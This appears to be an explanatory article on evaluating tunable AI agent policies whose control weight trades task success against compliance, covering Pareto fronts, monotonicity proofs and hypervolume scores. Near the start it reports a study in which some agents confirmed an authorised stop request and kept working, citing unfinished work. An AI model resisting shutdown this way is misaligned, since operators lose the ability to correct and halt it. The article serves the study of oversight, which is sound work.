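# Evaluating whether a tunable policy's tradeoff curve is reliable and monotone

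## What a tunable policy is and what its tradeoff curve shows

A tunable policy is an AI model that a developer trains once and that accepts a setting at run time for how much weight to give one objective against another. The objectives here are task success and compliance, which means obeying stated limits and legitimate instructions, including instructions to stop. To learn what the setting does, an evaluator runs the same policy at a series of settings (a sweep) and plots the results as a tradeoff curve, with each point labeled with the setting that produced it.

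One example of a tunable policy is a software agent that works in a company's code repository. In training, it earned reward for each task it finished, such as repairing a bug. It received a penalty whenever it continued after a request to stop or broke a limit, for instance by editing files outside its assigned folder. The operator, who runs the agent but did not train it, sets the control weight, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much compliance counts relative to finished work. At 0 only finished tasks count, and at 1 only compliance does. An operator might choose 0.2 for a throwaway prototype and 0.8 near a production database.

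Some AI agents already keep working after a stop request. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded agent sessions and observed what seven language models did next. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on one set of bug-fixing tasks and in 11.7% on a set of command-line tasks. Some agents checked the request's signature, confirmed that it came from their authorised operator, and continued anyway, citing unfinished work. The experiment shows the behaviour that a control weight would have to change, but it varied the task and the request's wording and timing rather than such a weight.

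### Rewards, penalties and policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. A penalty is a number that counts against the agent, which a designer can subtract from the reward or track separately. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation.

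For a language-model agent the situation is the text so far and the action is the next command. In the loop that Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) describe in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, the model writes a whole command, the environment executes it and returns a new state, and any reward attaches to the end of the command. For the software agent, a test suite could supply the task reward and a check of the command log could supply the penalty. With control weight *w*, the quantity that training pushes up is then

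(1 − *w*) × task reward + *w* × compliance reward,

where the compliance reward falls with every violation.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons not to train for a single value of *w*. The engineer has to guess a penalty, train, check the behaviour and repeat, and so sees only a few of the possible compromises. Guessing well is hard because results can respond non-linearly to the weights. In the paper's power system example, doubling the reward for power output need not double the output. Engineers also end up setting priorities that should be set by whoever is responsible for the outcome, and that person may later change their mind. A tunable policy gives this choice to the operator, but it is only worth having if changing *w* has a dependable effect.

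### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose an evaluator sweeps the software agent through five settings. At each setting, the evaluator gives the agent 100 ordinary tasks and 100 test runs in which a stop request arrives or a limit obstructs the task. The figures are invented.

| Control weight | Tasks finished (of 100) | Compliant runs (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 75 |
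| 0.5 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 65 | 88 |
| 1 | 40 | 97 |

Two separate scores are necessary because a single blended score cannot show whether an agent has become more obedient or merely less productive. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) scores tool-using agents this way, with one language model simulating the tools and another grading each finished run for safety and for helpfulness.

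The five results can be plotted with finished tasks on the horizontal axis and compliant runs on the vertical axis. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The result at 0.25 dominates the result at 0.5 because it has more finished tasks (84 against 70) and more compliant runs (75 against 70). No weighting of these two objectives gives a reason to prefer the result at 0.5. None of the other four results dominates another. They run from the lower right of the plot to the upper left, so each gain in compliance comes with fewer finished tasks.

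The Pareto front is the set of results that some policy could achieve on these tasks and that no other achievable result dominates. The four good points may lie on this front or well inside it. A sweep of one agent can't establish which, because a better agent might achieve a result that is not in the table, such as finishing 80 tasks with 82 compliant runs.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that when an objective has zero weight, as happens at either end of the scale, a policy can be optimal by its own score even if it could do better on that objective without doing worse on the others. An agent with weight 1 on compliance gives no weight to finishing work, so refusing every task doesn't lower its score. Its 40 finished tasks are therefore a poor guide to how much work must be given up for full compliance, and an agent at 0.95 might finish far more.

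### How a setting gets into a model

The simplest way to give the policy its setting is to write it into the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park put a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's request and train the model by reinforcement learning on rewards weighted in those proportions. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, similarly use a special marker for each objective, followed by its number. This approach needs no change to the model's architecture, but other text in the prompt can weaken the setting's effect. Lee and colleagues found that their method's advantage over others was largest on the dataset with longer prompts, and they attribute this to training that kept the prefix effective despite the added context. A software agent may accumulate hours of command output after the line that states its control weight, so it is worth testing the setting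 late in a session too.

A developer can also feed the operator's preference weights directly to the network. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that gives the agent the weights as an extra input alongside its observation of the environment. Each training batch uses different weights, and the training objective uses those same weights to combine the rewards. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) puts the weights inside small add-ons to a language model's layers, which are trained while the original model stays frozen. A few values in each add-on control how strongly its components act, and the operator's weights, multiplied by a learned scale factor, replace some of those values.

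Mixing works differently, because no single model ever learns the compromise. A developer trains one expert per objective, here one for finishing tasks and one for complying, and blends them on demand. Lee and colleagues describe three versions:

- Rewarded Soups averages the experts' internal parameters in the proportions that the operator asks for.
- Bone Soups starts from experts that each already had a lopsided mix of the objectives in training, and corrects for this when it computes the blend.
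- Multi-Objective Decoding leaves the experts intact and blends their probabilities for each next word, which means running all of them at every step.

These methods require much less training than a separate run for every setting, but their intermediate settings come from a combination rule that no training run has optimised. The software agent would be trained only at settings 0 and 1, and its behaviour at 0.5 would be extrapolated from those, so the middle of the curve needs the closest look.

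The setting can also be a cost limit. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy that takes the permitted amount of violation, ε, as its input. For each ε, the policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost at or below ε. Their example is a car that runs under one limit on an empty highway and another in a crowded city. The method still uses a weight internally, solving for a multiplier on predicted cost that fits each limit, but the operator never sees it. Unlike with a control weight, lower numbers mean stricter behaviour and usually less reward. A cost limit also makes failure easier to show. If an operator allows 5 violations per 100 runs and the agent reliably commits 9, the policy has failed at that setting, regardless of its results at other settings.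 A control weight of 0.75 doesn't specify a number of violations, so an evaluator can judge it only against the results at other settings.

### The front, the points and the map

Readers of a tradeoff curve can easily confuse the best achievable results, the results one policy reaches, and which setting produces each of those results.

The Pareto front is a property of the task. Zhong and colleagues prove that their method recovers the whole front, provided that the model can maximise the weighted objective at every setting and can represent every possible distribution of responses. They consider these conditions easy to satisfy. That seems optimistic, since a sweep is run largely to check whether a trained model maximises the objective at every setting. Lee and colleagues report that training on a fixed spread of settings leaves the hard regions under-trained, and that which regions are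 hard depends on the objectives. A policy's points may therefore lie close to the front in one stretch and fall short of it in another.

A plot without labels doesn't show which setting produced each point. If we swap two labels in the table, 0.25 yields 65 finished tasks with 88 compliant runs, and 0.75 yields 84 with 75. The points stay in the same positions, so any score that depends only on those positions is unchanged, including hypervolume, the area of results that the points dominate. Yet an operator who raises the control weight from 0.25 to 0.75 now gets 13 fewer compliant runs. Such scores don't measure what De las Heras Molins and colleagues call controllability, the degree to which changes in the setting produce the intended changes in behaviour. They point out that an agent that ignores its setting can still do well on the usual scores.

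A correct map need not be smooth, either. Suppose a perfect chooser can pick only from the results in the table and maximises (1 − *w*) × tasks + *w* × compliance. Moving from 84 tasks and 75 compliant runs to 65 and 88 loses 19 tasks and gains 13 compliant runs, which raises this score only when *w* exceeds 19/32, or about 0.59. The chooser's behaviour therefore stays the same from roughly 0.29 to 0.59, where the two results tie, and jumps just above that. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, treat this as a general weakness of weighted sums, because one setting can have many equally good results and a policy can switch abruptly between them. They prove that a smooth, non-linear way of combining the objectives gives each setting exactly one best result, which moves continuously with the setting as long as no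 weight gets too close to zero. The proof covers problems with finitely many situations and actions, and they offer no such analysis for deep networks. Still, a flat stretch or a sudden step in a measured curve is not by itself evidence of a fault. A fall in compliance as the weight rises, like the one between 0.25 and 0.5 in the table, is harder to explain without one.

There is also some disagreement about what the control weight means. He and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. Agents trained on a plain weighted sum of the two rewards were dominated by one of them, whatever the stated weights. Their method adds a penalty for the distance between the rewards and the stated weights, and its results spread out in the requested proportions. They describe the weighted-sum agents as failing to follow the preference, but that depends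 on what the weight means. Catching only fish at 50/50 is wrong if the weight is a requested share of the results, but it can be right if the weight is an exchange rate between fish and wood and fish are easier to come by. The developer of the software agent has to say which meaning applies, or one competent evaluator could pass a curve that another fails.

### What an evaluation has to establish

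Evaluating the tradeoff curve means checking whether the set of points is good, whether the policy's behaviour follows the setting, whether it still does so on new tasks, and whether the result holds under another scorer.

If the points on the curve are poor, the operator gives up more performance than necessary. Setting the software agent to 0.5 instead of 0.25 results in 14 fewer finished tasks and 5 fewer compliant runs. Changing the setting also can't produce a compromise that the policy never learned.

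An operator whose agent does not follow its setting has a more serious problem, because they can no longer reliably correct the agent. People tend to turn up a safety control after something has gone wrong. If the higher setting makes the agent comply less, turning it up makes another incident more likely, and the operator may not find out until that incident happens.

Good behaviour on familiar tasks can also fail to carry over to new ones, in which case the operator's test results no longer predict how the policy will behave once deployed. Biyani and colleagues found that the same model's failures differed widely between kinds of task. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) includes a more controlled comparison, in which a small language model learned to operate customer-management software by imitating a larger one. When the larger model worked without safety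 requirements, the small model's imitation error rose only slightly, from 15.8 on familiar tasks to 16.9 on unseen ones. When the larger model worked under safety requirements, the error rose from 16.5 to 25.9. The comparison involved no control weight, so it bears on tunable policies only indirectly, but it suggests that the cautious part of a behaviour may carry over least well.

The scorer matters because it is often a reward model, which is trained to approximate human judgment. Training hard against a reward model can raise its score while true quality falls, a problem researchers call overoptimization. Lee and colleagues rescored responses from several methods using reward models that had not been used in training. Their own method stayed ahead, but the scores of a rival called Rewards-in-Context, which had trained well under the original scorers, collapsed. An operator who relies on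 a curve like the rival's can control the original scorer's ratings, but perhaps little else. The software agent is easier to evaluate than most policies because part of its compliance can be checked from a log. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) counts an agent as stopped only if it issues no further commands after the halt arrives. Deciding whether a bug is really fixed, or whether an odd file access broke the intent of a limit, still takes judgment, so a second scorer is worthwhile for those questions.

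## When theory guarantees that a heavier penalty lowers violations

If a policy exactly maximises its score at every penalty setting, a heavier penalty can't increase its violations. The proof is short and assumes little about the task. However, trained models usually fail to meet at least one of its conditions, and a small deviation can allow a large rise in violations.

### The basic inequality

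Let *T* be a policy's average return per task and *C* its average number of violations per task. With a penalty of λ per violation, the policy's score is *T* − λ*C*. If the compliance reward is −*C*, this score is the earlier weighted sum, (1 − *w*)*T* − *wC*, divided by 1 − *w*, with λ = *w*/(1 − *w*). Control weights of 0.5 and 0.75 then correspond to λ = 1 and λ = 3.

Suppose the policy achieves *T* and *C* at penalty λ, and *T*′ and *C*′ at a heavier penalty λ′. If each result is the best available at its own penalty, then

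*T* − λ*C* ≥ *T*′ − λ*C*′

*T*′ − λ′*C*′ ≥ *T* − λ′*C*

Adding the two lines cancels the task returns and leaves

(λ′ − λ)(*C* − *C*′) ≥ 0.

Since λ′ is larger than λ, *C*′ can't be larger than *C*. By the first line, task return can't rise either. Together, the two lines also give a way to check for optimality, because whenever violations fall, the task return lost per avoided violation must lie between λ and λ′. If an agent loses 5 units of return per avoided violation when λ goes from 1 to 2, it was not optimal in at least one of those settings.

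The argument doesn't require a smooth or convex problem. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, a 1963 operations research paper, makes the same point that penalties of this kind (Lagrange multipliers) work for any objective over any set of options. But the same policies must be available at both settings, and *T* and *C* must be measured the same way, on the same mix of tasks. The result also covers only the total. If *C* counts ignored stop requests and forbidden file edits together, a heavier penalty could increase ignored stop requests, as long as forbidden edits fall by more.

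### Adding a penalty for straying from the starting model

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often also subtract a regularizer, β*D*, where *D* measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model and β is a fixed number. The proof still holds, because we can replace *T* with *T* − β*D* throughout and the same terms cancel. Violations still can't rise with λ. However, task return *T* can now rise as λ increases, because only *T* − β*D* has to stay level or fall.

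The usual choice for *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. For this choice, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the optimal policy exactly. It multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp((*T* − λ*C*)/β), with *T* and *C* now the scores of that single response, and rescales the results to sum to 1. From their derivatives, expected cost changes with λ at the rate

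−(variance of *C* among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts)/β.

Expected cost therefore falls smoothly. It falls fastest where the policy's responses to the same prompt still vary widely in cost, and levels off once they all have about the same cost.

The choice of scale matters once there is a regularizer. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, use a common set-up in which the weights on the objectives sum to one and the regularizer has its own fixed coefficient. Raising the control weight then also lowers the weight on task success, while the penalty for straying stays the same. If we write *S* for compliance and add the two optimality inequalities again, all that remains is

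*S*′ − *S* ≥ *T*′ − *T*.

Compliance can fall as *w* rises, provided that task success falls at least as much. Suppose a heavily trained software agent finishes 80% of its tasks, complies in 90% of runs and incurs a straying penalty of 0.30. A lightly trained one finishes 50%, complies in 85% and incurs a penalty of 0.10. Their scores tie at *w* = 0.4. Above that, the lightly trained agent scores higher, so raising *w* to get more compliance lowers it from 90% to 85%, even with perfect optimisation.

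With a KL penalty, this reversal requires the covariance between task score and compliance score to exceed the variance of the compliance score, so responses that comply better would also have to be much better at the task. This cannot happen when the objectives conflict. Lee and colleagues found that, on two dialogue datasets, their harmlessness and helpfulness scorers agreed on which of two responses was better only about 26% of the time, so a reversal is unlikely there. It seems more plausible for a software agent, because a more competent agent may both fix more bugs and break fewer rules. A developer can avoid the problem by holding the weight on task success at 1 and varying only λ.

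### Penalties applied one step at a time

The formula of Chittepu and colleagues applies to whole responses, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To follow the optimal policy exactly, it would have to sum over every possible continuation before choosing each token, which is infeasible. Chittepu and colleagues therefore call their method a heuristic when it steers individual tokens. Best-of-N sampling instead draws N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This is the exact maximum over the batch, so by the basic inequality, a larger λ can't pick a response with a higher cost score from the same batch.

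A guarantee about single actions may likewise not extend to whole episodes. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) reweight a trained policy's action probabilities by exp(−λ × predicted cost). They prove that, for a given history, the expected predicted cost of the next action never rises with λ. They also warn that the actual cost of an episode may still rise, because different actions lead to different histories and the predictor looks only one step ahead. For example, the software agent might avoid one small violation, such as reading a configuration file outside its folder, and guess the contents instead. If the guess is wrong and the repair takes three forbidden edits, the heavier penalty results in three violations instead of one. In five simulated environments, mean episode cost was lower with their adjustment than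 without it, but that comparison didn't test a range of λ values.

### How much training error can undo

No training run finds the exact optimum. Suppose the policy's score falls short of the best available by ε at λ and by ε′ at λ′. Each of the two inequalities then holds only up to its error, and adding them gives

*C*′ − *C* ≤ (ε + ε′)/(λ′ − λ).

If each error is 0.02 and the penalty settings are 0.1 apart, violations can rise by as much as (0.02 + 0.02)/0.1 = 0.4 per task, or 40 per 100 tasks.

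A rise that large is possible because very different policies can have almost the same score, which leaves training almost no signal to tell them apart. Suppose a cautious policy has *T* = 0.50 and *C* = 0.1, and a reckless one has *T* = 0.92 and *C* = 0.5. The reckless policy scores higher at λ = 1, by 0.42 to 0.40, but the cautious policy scores higher at λ = 1.1, by 0.39 to 0.37. If training falls 0.02 short of the better score each time, it picks the cautious policy at the lighter penalty and the reckless one at the heavier penalty, and violations rise fivefold.

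The bound grows as settings get closer together. With the same errors, settings 0.05 apart allow a rise of up to 0.8, while settings 1 apart allow only 0.04. A reversal between neighbouring settings can therefore occur even when training was nearly perfect by its own score, whereas the same reversal between distant settings indicates a much larger error. The operator is worse off in both cases. If training was near-optimal, the remedy may be to use fewer, more widely spaced settings, but a large error calls for more training.

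Lee and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate the error by training a separate model for each of several weights and comparing its score with that of the tunable policy. The worst error is at least as large as the largest gap, since the separate models aren't perfect either. Kim and colleagues note that the exact optimum is generally unavailable when fine-tuning language models, and they measure against the best that the available training procedure can achieve.

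The errors also tend to differ between settings. Most tunable policies maximise the average score over a range of weights, and Lee and colleagues prove that doing so can favour a policy that scores poorly at hard weights. If a fifth of the training weights are hard, and a policy's score falls by 0.1 at those weights but rises by 0.1 at the rest, its average rises by 0.06. The bound on violations is then loosest around the hard weights.

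### Three or more objectives

Suppose the operator of the software agent sets separate weights for finishing tasks, staying within file limits and obeying stop requests. Adding the optimality inequalities then gives a single condition, that the products of each objective's change in weight and change in result must sum to at least zero. One objective's result may therefore move in the opposite direction to its weight if the other products offset it.

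| | Finishing tasks | File limits | Stop requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Best policy's results | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Second weights | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Best policy's results | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If these are the only two policies available, each is optimal for its own weights. Under the first weights, the first policy scores 0.70 and the second scores 0.61. Under the second weights, they score 0.55 and 0.74. The weight on file limits rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the agent's result on file limits falls from 0.8 to 0.6 because the weight on stop requests rises by more.

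According to De las Heras Molins and colleagues, it is natural to assume that each objective's return rises with its own weight, and this assumption is often implicit. With three objectives, even a perfect policy can violate it. An evaluator can restore the guarantee by raising one weight at a time and keeping the others in fixed proportion to each other. The other objectives then act as a single *T*, and the two-objective proof applies as long as there is no separate regularizer.

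### Flat stretches, jumps and unreachable compromises

An exactly optimal policy, like the perfect chooser described earlier, can have flat stretches and jumps, which can put a good compromise almost or entirely out of reach. Suppose only three policies are available: a fast one with *T* = 1.0 and *C* = 0.5, a middle one with *T* = 0.85 and *C* = 0.3, and a strict one with *T* = 0.6 and *C* = 0. The table gives their scores and those of a weaker version of the middle policy.

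| λ | Fast (1.0, 0.5) | Middle (0.85, 0.3) | Strict (0.6, 0) | Weaker middle (0.80, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The middle policy scores higher than the fast one once λ exceeds 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, and lower than the strict one once λ exceeds 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83. Violations are therefore 0.5 below the first threshold, 0.3 between the two, and 0 above the second. In terms of the control weight, the middle interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.45. A sweep of the control weight in steps of 0.1 would miss it, and the evaluator might conclude that the agent has only two behaviours.

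If the middle policy's return is 0.80, no value of λ makes it optimal, because it beats the fast policy only when λ is above 1 and the strict policy only when λ is below 0.67. Yet no other policy in the list dominates it, since the fast policy has more violations and the strict policy has a lower return. An operator who wants at most 0.3 violations per task would have good reason to choose the middle policy, but couldn't get it by adjusting λ.

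Weighted sums in general can miss parts of the front. Maximising one is like sliding a straight line across a plot of the results until it touches the last available point. The line can touch the parts of the front that bulge outward, but it passes over the dents. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, argue geometrically that weighted sums reach every part of the front only when it is convex, meaning that it has no dents. If the whole front curves inward, a weighted sum picks only the two ends. For example, if the best return for a given number of violations is *T* = *C*², with *C* between 0 and 1, maximising *T* − λ*C* gives *C* = 1 for every λ below 1 and *C* = 0 for every λ above 1.

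Even when the front has no dents, evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced results. Das and Dennis explain that each weight selects the point where the front has a matching slope. If the front is *T* = √*C*, the optimal number of violations is 1/(4λ²), so raising λ from 0.5 to 1 removes 0.75 violations per task, while raising it from 1 to 1.5 removes only 0.14 more. Kim and colleagues give an example from a language model with one scorer for general quality and another for safety. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model gave almost the same answer with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as with full weight on safety, but weights of about 0.7 and 0.3 produced an answer unlike those at either extreme. This is a single prompt, but it shows why an evaluator should add settings where the behaviour changes instead of spacing them evenly.

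### Filling the gaps

An operator can fill a dent in the tradeoff curve by choosing between policies at random. Running the fast policy on 60% of tasks and the strict one on 40% gives an average return of 0.84 with 0.3 violations per task. This mixture dominates the weaker middle policy, which has the same violations but a return of 0.80. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) uses this kind of comparison to define the convex hull, the set of policies that no mixture of other policies dominates. The weaker middle policy is on the Pareto front of the list but not on the convex hull.

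Allowing policies to choose at random removes the dents in the tradeoff curve. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that the average returns of all randomised policies form a convex shape with flat faces, and contrasts this with a simple choice among fixed options, where weighted sums miss some undominated ones. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that no policy can dominate a mixture of policies on the outer surface of that shape. In the class of problems that *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers, a policy can reach any point on an edge between two neighbouring corners of the front by choosing at random in at most one situation.

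Random choice between policies doesn't make λ a better control, however. In the example, every mixture of the fast and strict policies has the same score at λ = 0.8, and no mixture wins at any other value, so the operator has to set the mixing probability directly or state a cost limit. A mixture also achieves the compromise only on average. Each run is either fast, with 0.5 expected violations, or strict, with none, which is little help to someone who wants moderate caution every time. A single neural network may also be unable to reproduce the mixture. Lee and colleagues call it an idealisation to assume that one model's possible policies include every mixture of them.

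Another solution is to change the score. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. Take the ideal to be a return of 1.0 with no violations, and weight both shortfalls equally. The largest shortfall is 0.5 for the fast policy and 0.4 for the strict one. The weaker middle policy falls short by 0.2 in return and 0.3 in violations, so its largest shortfall is 0.3. The score therefore selects this policy, which no λ could reach. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, compares weighted sums with three other formulas on one convex and one concave front, and notes that the choice of formula affects both which compromises are reachable and how to interpret the preference settings.

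### Why blending models carries no such guarantee

Choosing between two models at random for each task gives results on the straight line between theirs, but averaging their parameters doesn't, because a network's behaviour isn't proportional to its parameters. For example, suppose a toy model multiplies two parameters and complies fully when the product is 1. Experts with parameters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both comply, but their average, (0, 0), doesn't comply at all. Such a severe failure is less likely when the experts start from the same model, as parameter averaging requires. Even then, the monotonicity proof doesn't cover the averaged model, because the proof compares policies that each maximise a score and the averaged model doesn't maximise one.

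Blending the experts' outputs has a better theoretical basis. If each expert is exactly optimal for its own objective under the same KL penalty, then multiplying their probabilities for whole responses, each raised to the power of its weight, gives the optimum for the weighted sum of the objectives. The weights still sum to one, so compliance can fall when the two scores are strongly correlated. In practice, blending happens token by token, which only approximates the optimum.

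Blending at each step can produce violations that neither expert commits. Suppose one expert backs up a database and then edits the original, while the other makes no backup and edits a test copy. Both are safe. If the blended policy picks between them with equal probability at each step, and neither expert adapts to the earlier action, it edits the original without a backup in a quarter of runs.

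### What a cost limit guarantees instead

If the setting is a limit on violations, an exact solution meets it by definition. Loosening the limit only adds policies to choose from, so the best return can't fall. Violations can't fall either, unless two policies tie on return. A limit can also select policies in the dents of the tradeoff curve. For example, with a limit of 0.3 and no random mixing, the best choice among the fast, strict and weaker middle policies is the weaker middle one.

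Training error matters less when the policy is given a limit on violations than when it is given a penalty, because the error is not divided by a small gap between settings. If the policy exceeds each limit by at most 0.02, an agent with a limit of 0.2 commits at most 0.22 violations per task, however close the next setting is.

Many methods still search internally for a suitable λ. A policy that is optimal for some λ is also the best of all policies with no more violations than it has, which is why the 1963 paper on multipliers calls the method "fail-safe". But the search may find no λ whose optimal policy uses the full violation limit. With only the fast and strict policies, violations jump from 0.5 to 0 at λ = 0.8, so under a limit of 0.3 the agent must use the strict policy unless it can mix the two. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites a standard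 result that for a finite problem with one limit, mixing two non-random policies is enough for an optimal solution.

A KL penalty removes the jump and makes expected cost fall smoothly as λ rises, so Chittepu and colleagues can find λ by binary search. They assume that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. At the solution, either expected cost is below the limit and λ is zero, or expected cost equals the limit. They estimate λ from a small set of prompts and caution that the estimate may be inaccurate if deployment prompts differ from that set. Kwon and colleagues instead adjust λ during deployment, raising it after an episode that exceeds the budget and lowering it after one that stays under. They don't guarantee that the agent meets the budget.

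All of these limits apply to the average number of violations per run. An agent that commits one violation in each of 30 runs out of 100 meets a limit of 0.3, and so does an agent that commits all 30 in a single run. An operator who needs to prevent the second case has to limit the worst runs separately.

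## Measuring the quality of the curve with hypervolume and related scores

Theory guarantees little about a trained policy, so an evaluator has to measure its tradeoff curve and compare it with those of other policies. Researchers usually reduce each curve to a few numbers, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues call hypervolume arguably the most commonly reported. Hypervolume summarises how good and how varied a policy's results are, but it depends on a reference point that the evaluator chooses.

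### Computing hypervolume

Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define hypervolume as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a fixed reference point. When higher is better on every objective, the hypervolume of a set *P* with reference point *r* is

HV(*P*, *r*) = volume of the union of the boxes [*r*, *p*] for all points *p* in *P*.

The box [*r*, *p*] contains every result that is at least as good as *r* and no better than *p* on each objective. With two objectives, the boxes are rectangles that share a corner at *r*, and the union counts any overlap only once.

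Suppose a sweep of the software agent at control weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gives the results (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.6), (0.4, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.9). The first number is the share of tasks finished and the second is the share of compliant runs. The reference point is (0, 0), the worst possible result. Bringmann and Friedrich (2010), in *The Maximum Hypervolume Set Yields Near-optimal Approximation*, cut the area into vertical strips. If we sort the points by task result *x*, from lowest to highest, and write *y* for compliance, the hypervolume is the sum of

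(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₋₁) × (*y*ᵢ − *r*ᵧ),

where *x*₀ is the reference point's task value and *r*ᵧ is its compliance value.

| Point | Width of strip | Height of strip | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| (0.7, 0.6) | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The total is 0.56.

### Curves that ignore or reverse the setting

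Because hypervolume depends only on the positions of the points, it is still 0.56 if we reverse the labels, so that 0.2 gives (0.2, 0.9) and 0.8 gives (0.9, 0.2).

A policy that ignores its setting can even score higher. Suppose one always lands on (0.75, 0.75). Its hypervolume is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, slightly more than that of the policy that responds correctly. Its single result dominates (0.7, 0.6), and many operators would be happy with it. But an operator who needs 90% compliance can't get it, because changing the control weight has no effect.

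### Choosing the reference point

Moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (−1, −1) reverses the ranking. The areas of the responsive policy's strips now add up to 1.2 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 3.36. The fixed policy's area is 1.75 × 1.75, or about 3.06.

Moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (−*k*, −*k*) adds *k* × (highest task result + highest compliance result) + *k*² to a policy's hypervolume. The two highest results add up to 1.8 for the responsive policy and 1.5 for the fixed one, so the responsive policy overtakes the fixed one once *k* exceeds 0.0025/0.3, or about 0.008.

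The formula also shows that a distant reference point makes hypervolume depend mostly on the two ends of the curve. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) illustrates this with two sets of costs, where lower is better. One set has only the extreme points (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the other has only four evenly spaced points between them. With the reference point at (6, 6), the inner points score higher, 19 to 11, but at (11, 11) the extreme points score higher, 96 to 94. The paper recommends a distant reference point for people who care most about the extremes. In an example from *Dominance Move* (2017), one set leads another 44 to 40 with the reference point at (11, 9) but trails 48 to 49 with it at (10, 11).

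A reference point can also be too close. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) points out that a result outside the region the reference point defines contributes nothing. If the evaluator of the software agent used (0.3, 0.3), the calculation would exclude the results at both ends of the sweep, including the most compliant one.

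A common rule places the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the nadir point, which combines the worst value on each objective among the undominated results. *Hypervolume-based multiobjective optimization* (2012) offers some theoretical support for staying close to the nadir. If some finite reference point keeps both extremes of a front in the highest-scoring set, one slightly worse than the nadir also does so as the number of points grows without limit, though a sweep of five or ten settings is far from that limit.

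When each objective has a natural worst value, it makes sense to use those values as the reference point. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) sets the reference point to zero for objectives measured by accuracy, because accuracy can't go lower. Zero also suits the share of tasks finished and the share of runs that comply, and it doesn't depend on which other policies are compared.

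### Normalization

Reward models have no natural units, and their scales can greatly change the size of a hypervolume. In the language-model experiments of Zhong and colleagues, hypervolumes range from 0.01 to 17,097, depending on the number of objectives and how the researchers measured them. They also multiplied the outputs of their own reward models by five to match those of another project. With two objectives, this multiplies every hypervolume by 25 if the reference point is also multiplied by five. The policies keep the same ranking, but their hypervolumes can't be compared with those from unscaled rewards.

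To put objectives on a common scale, researchers often use min–max normalization, which replaces each result *x* by

(*x* − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result).

De las Heras Molins and colleagues normalize rewards using the lowest and highest results across all the algorithms they compare in an environment, then place the reference point 0.1 beyond the nadir. Lee and colleagues keep the raw rewards and set the reference point at the lowest result of any method at any setting, minus a tenth of the range. In both cases, a policy's hypervolume depends on which other methods are in the comparison.

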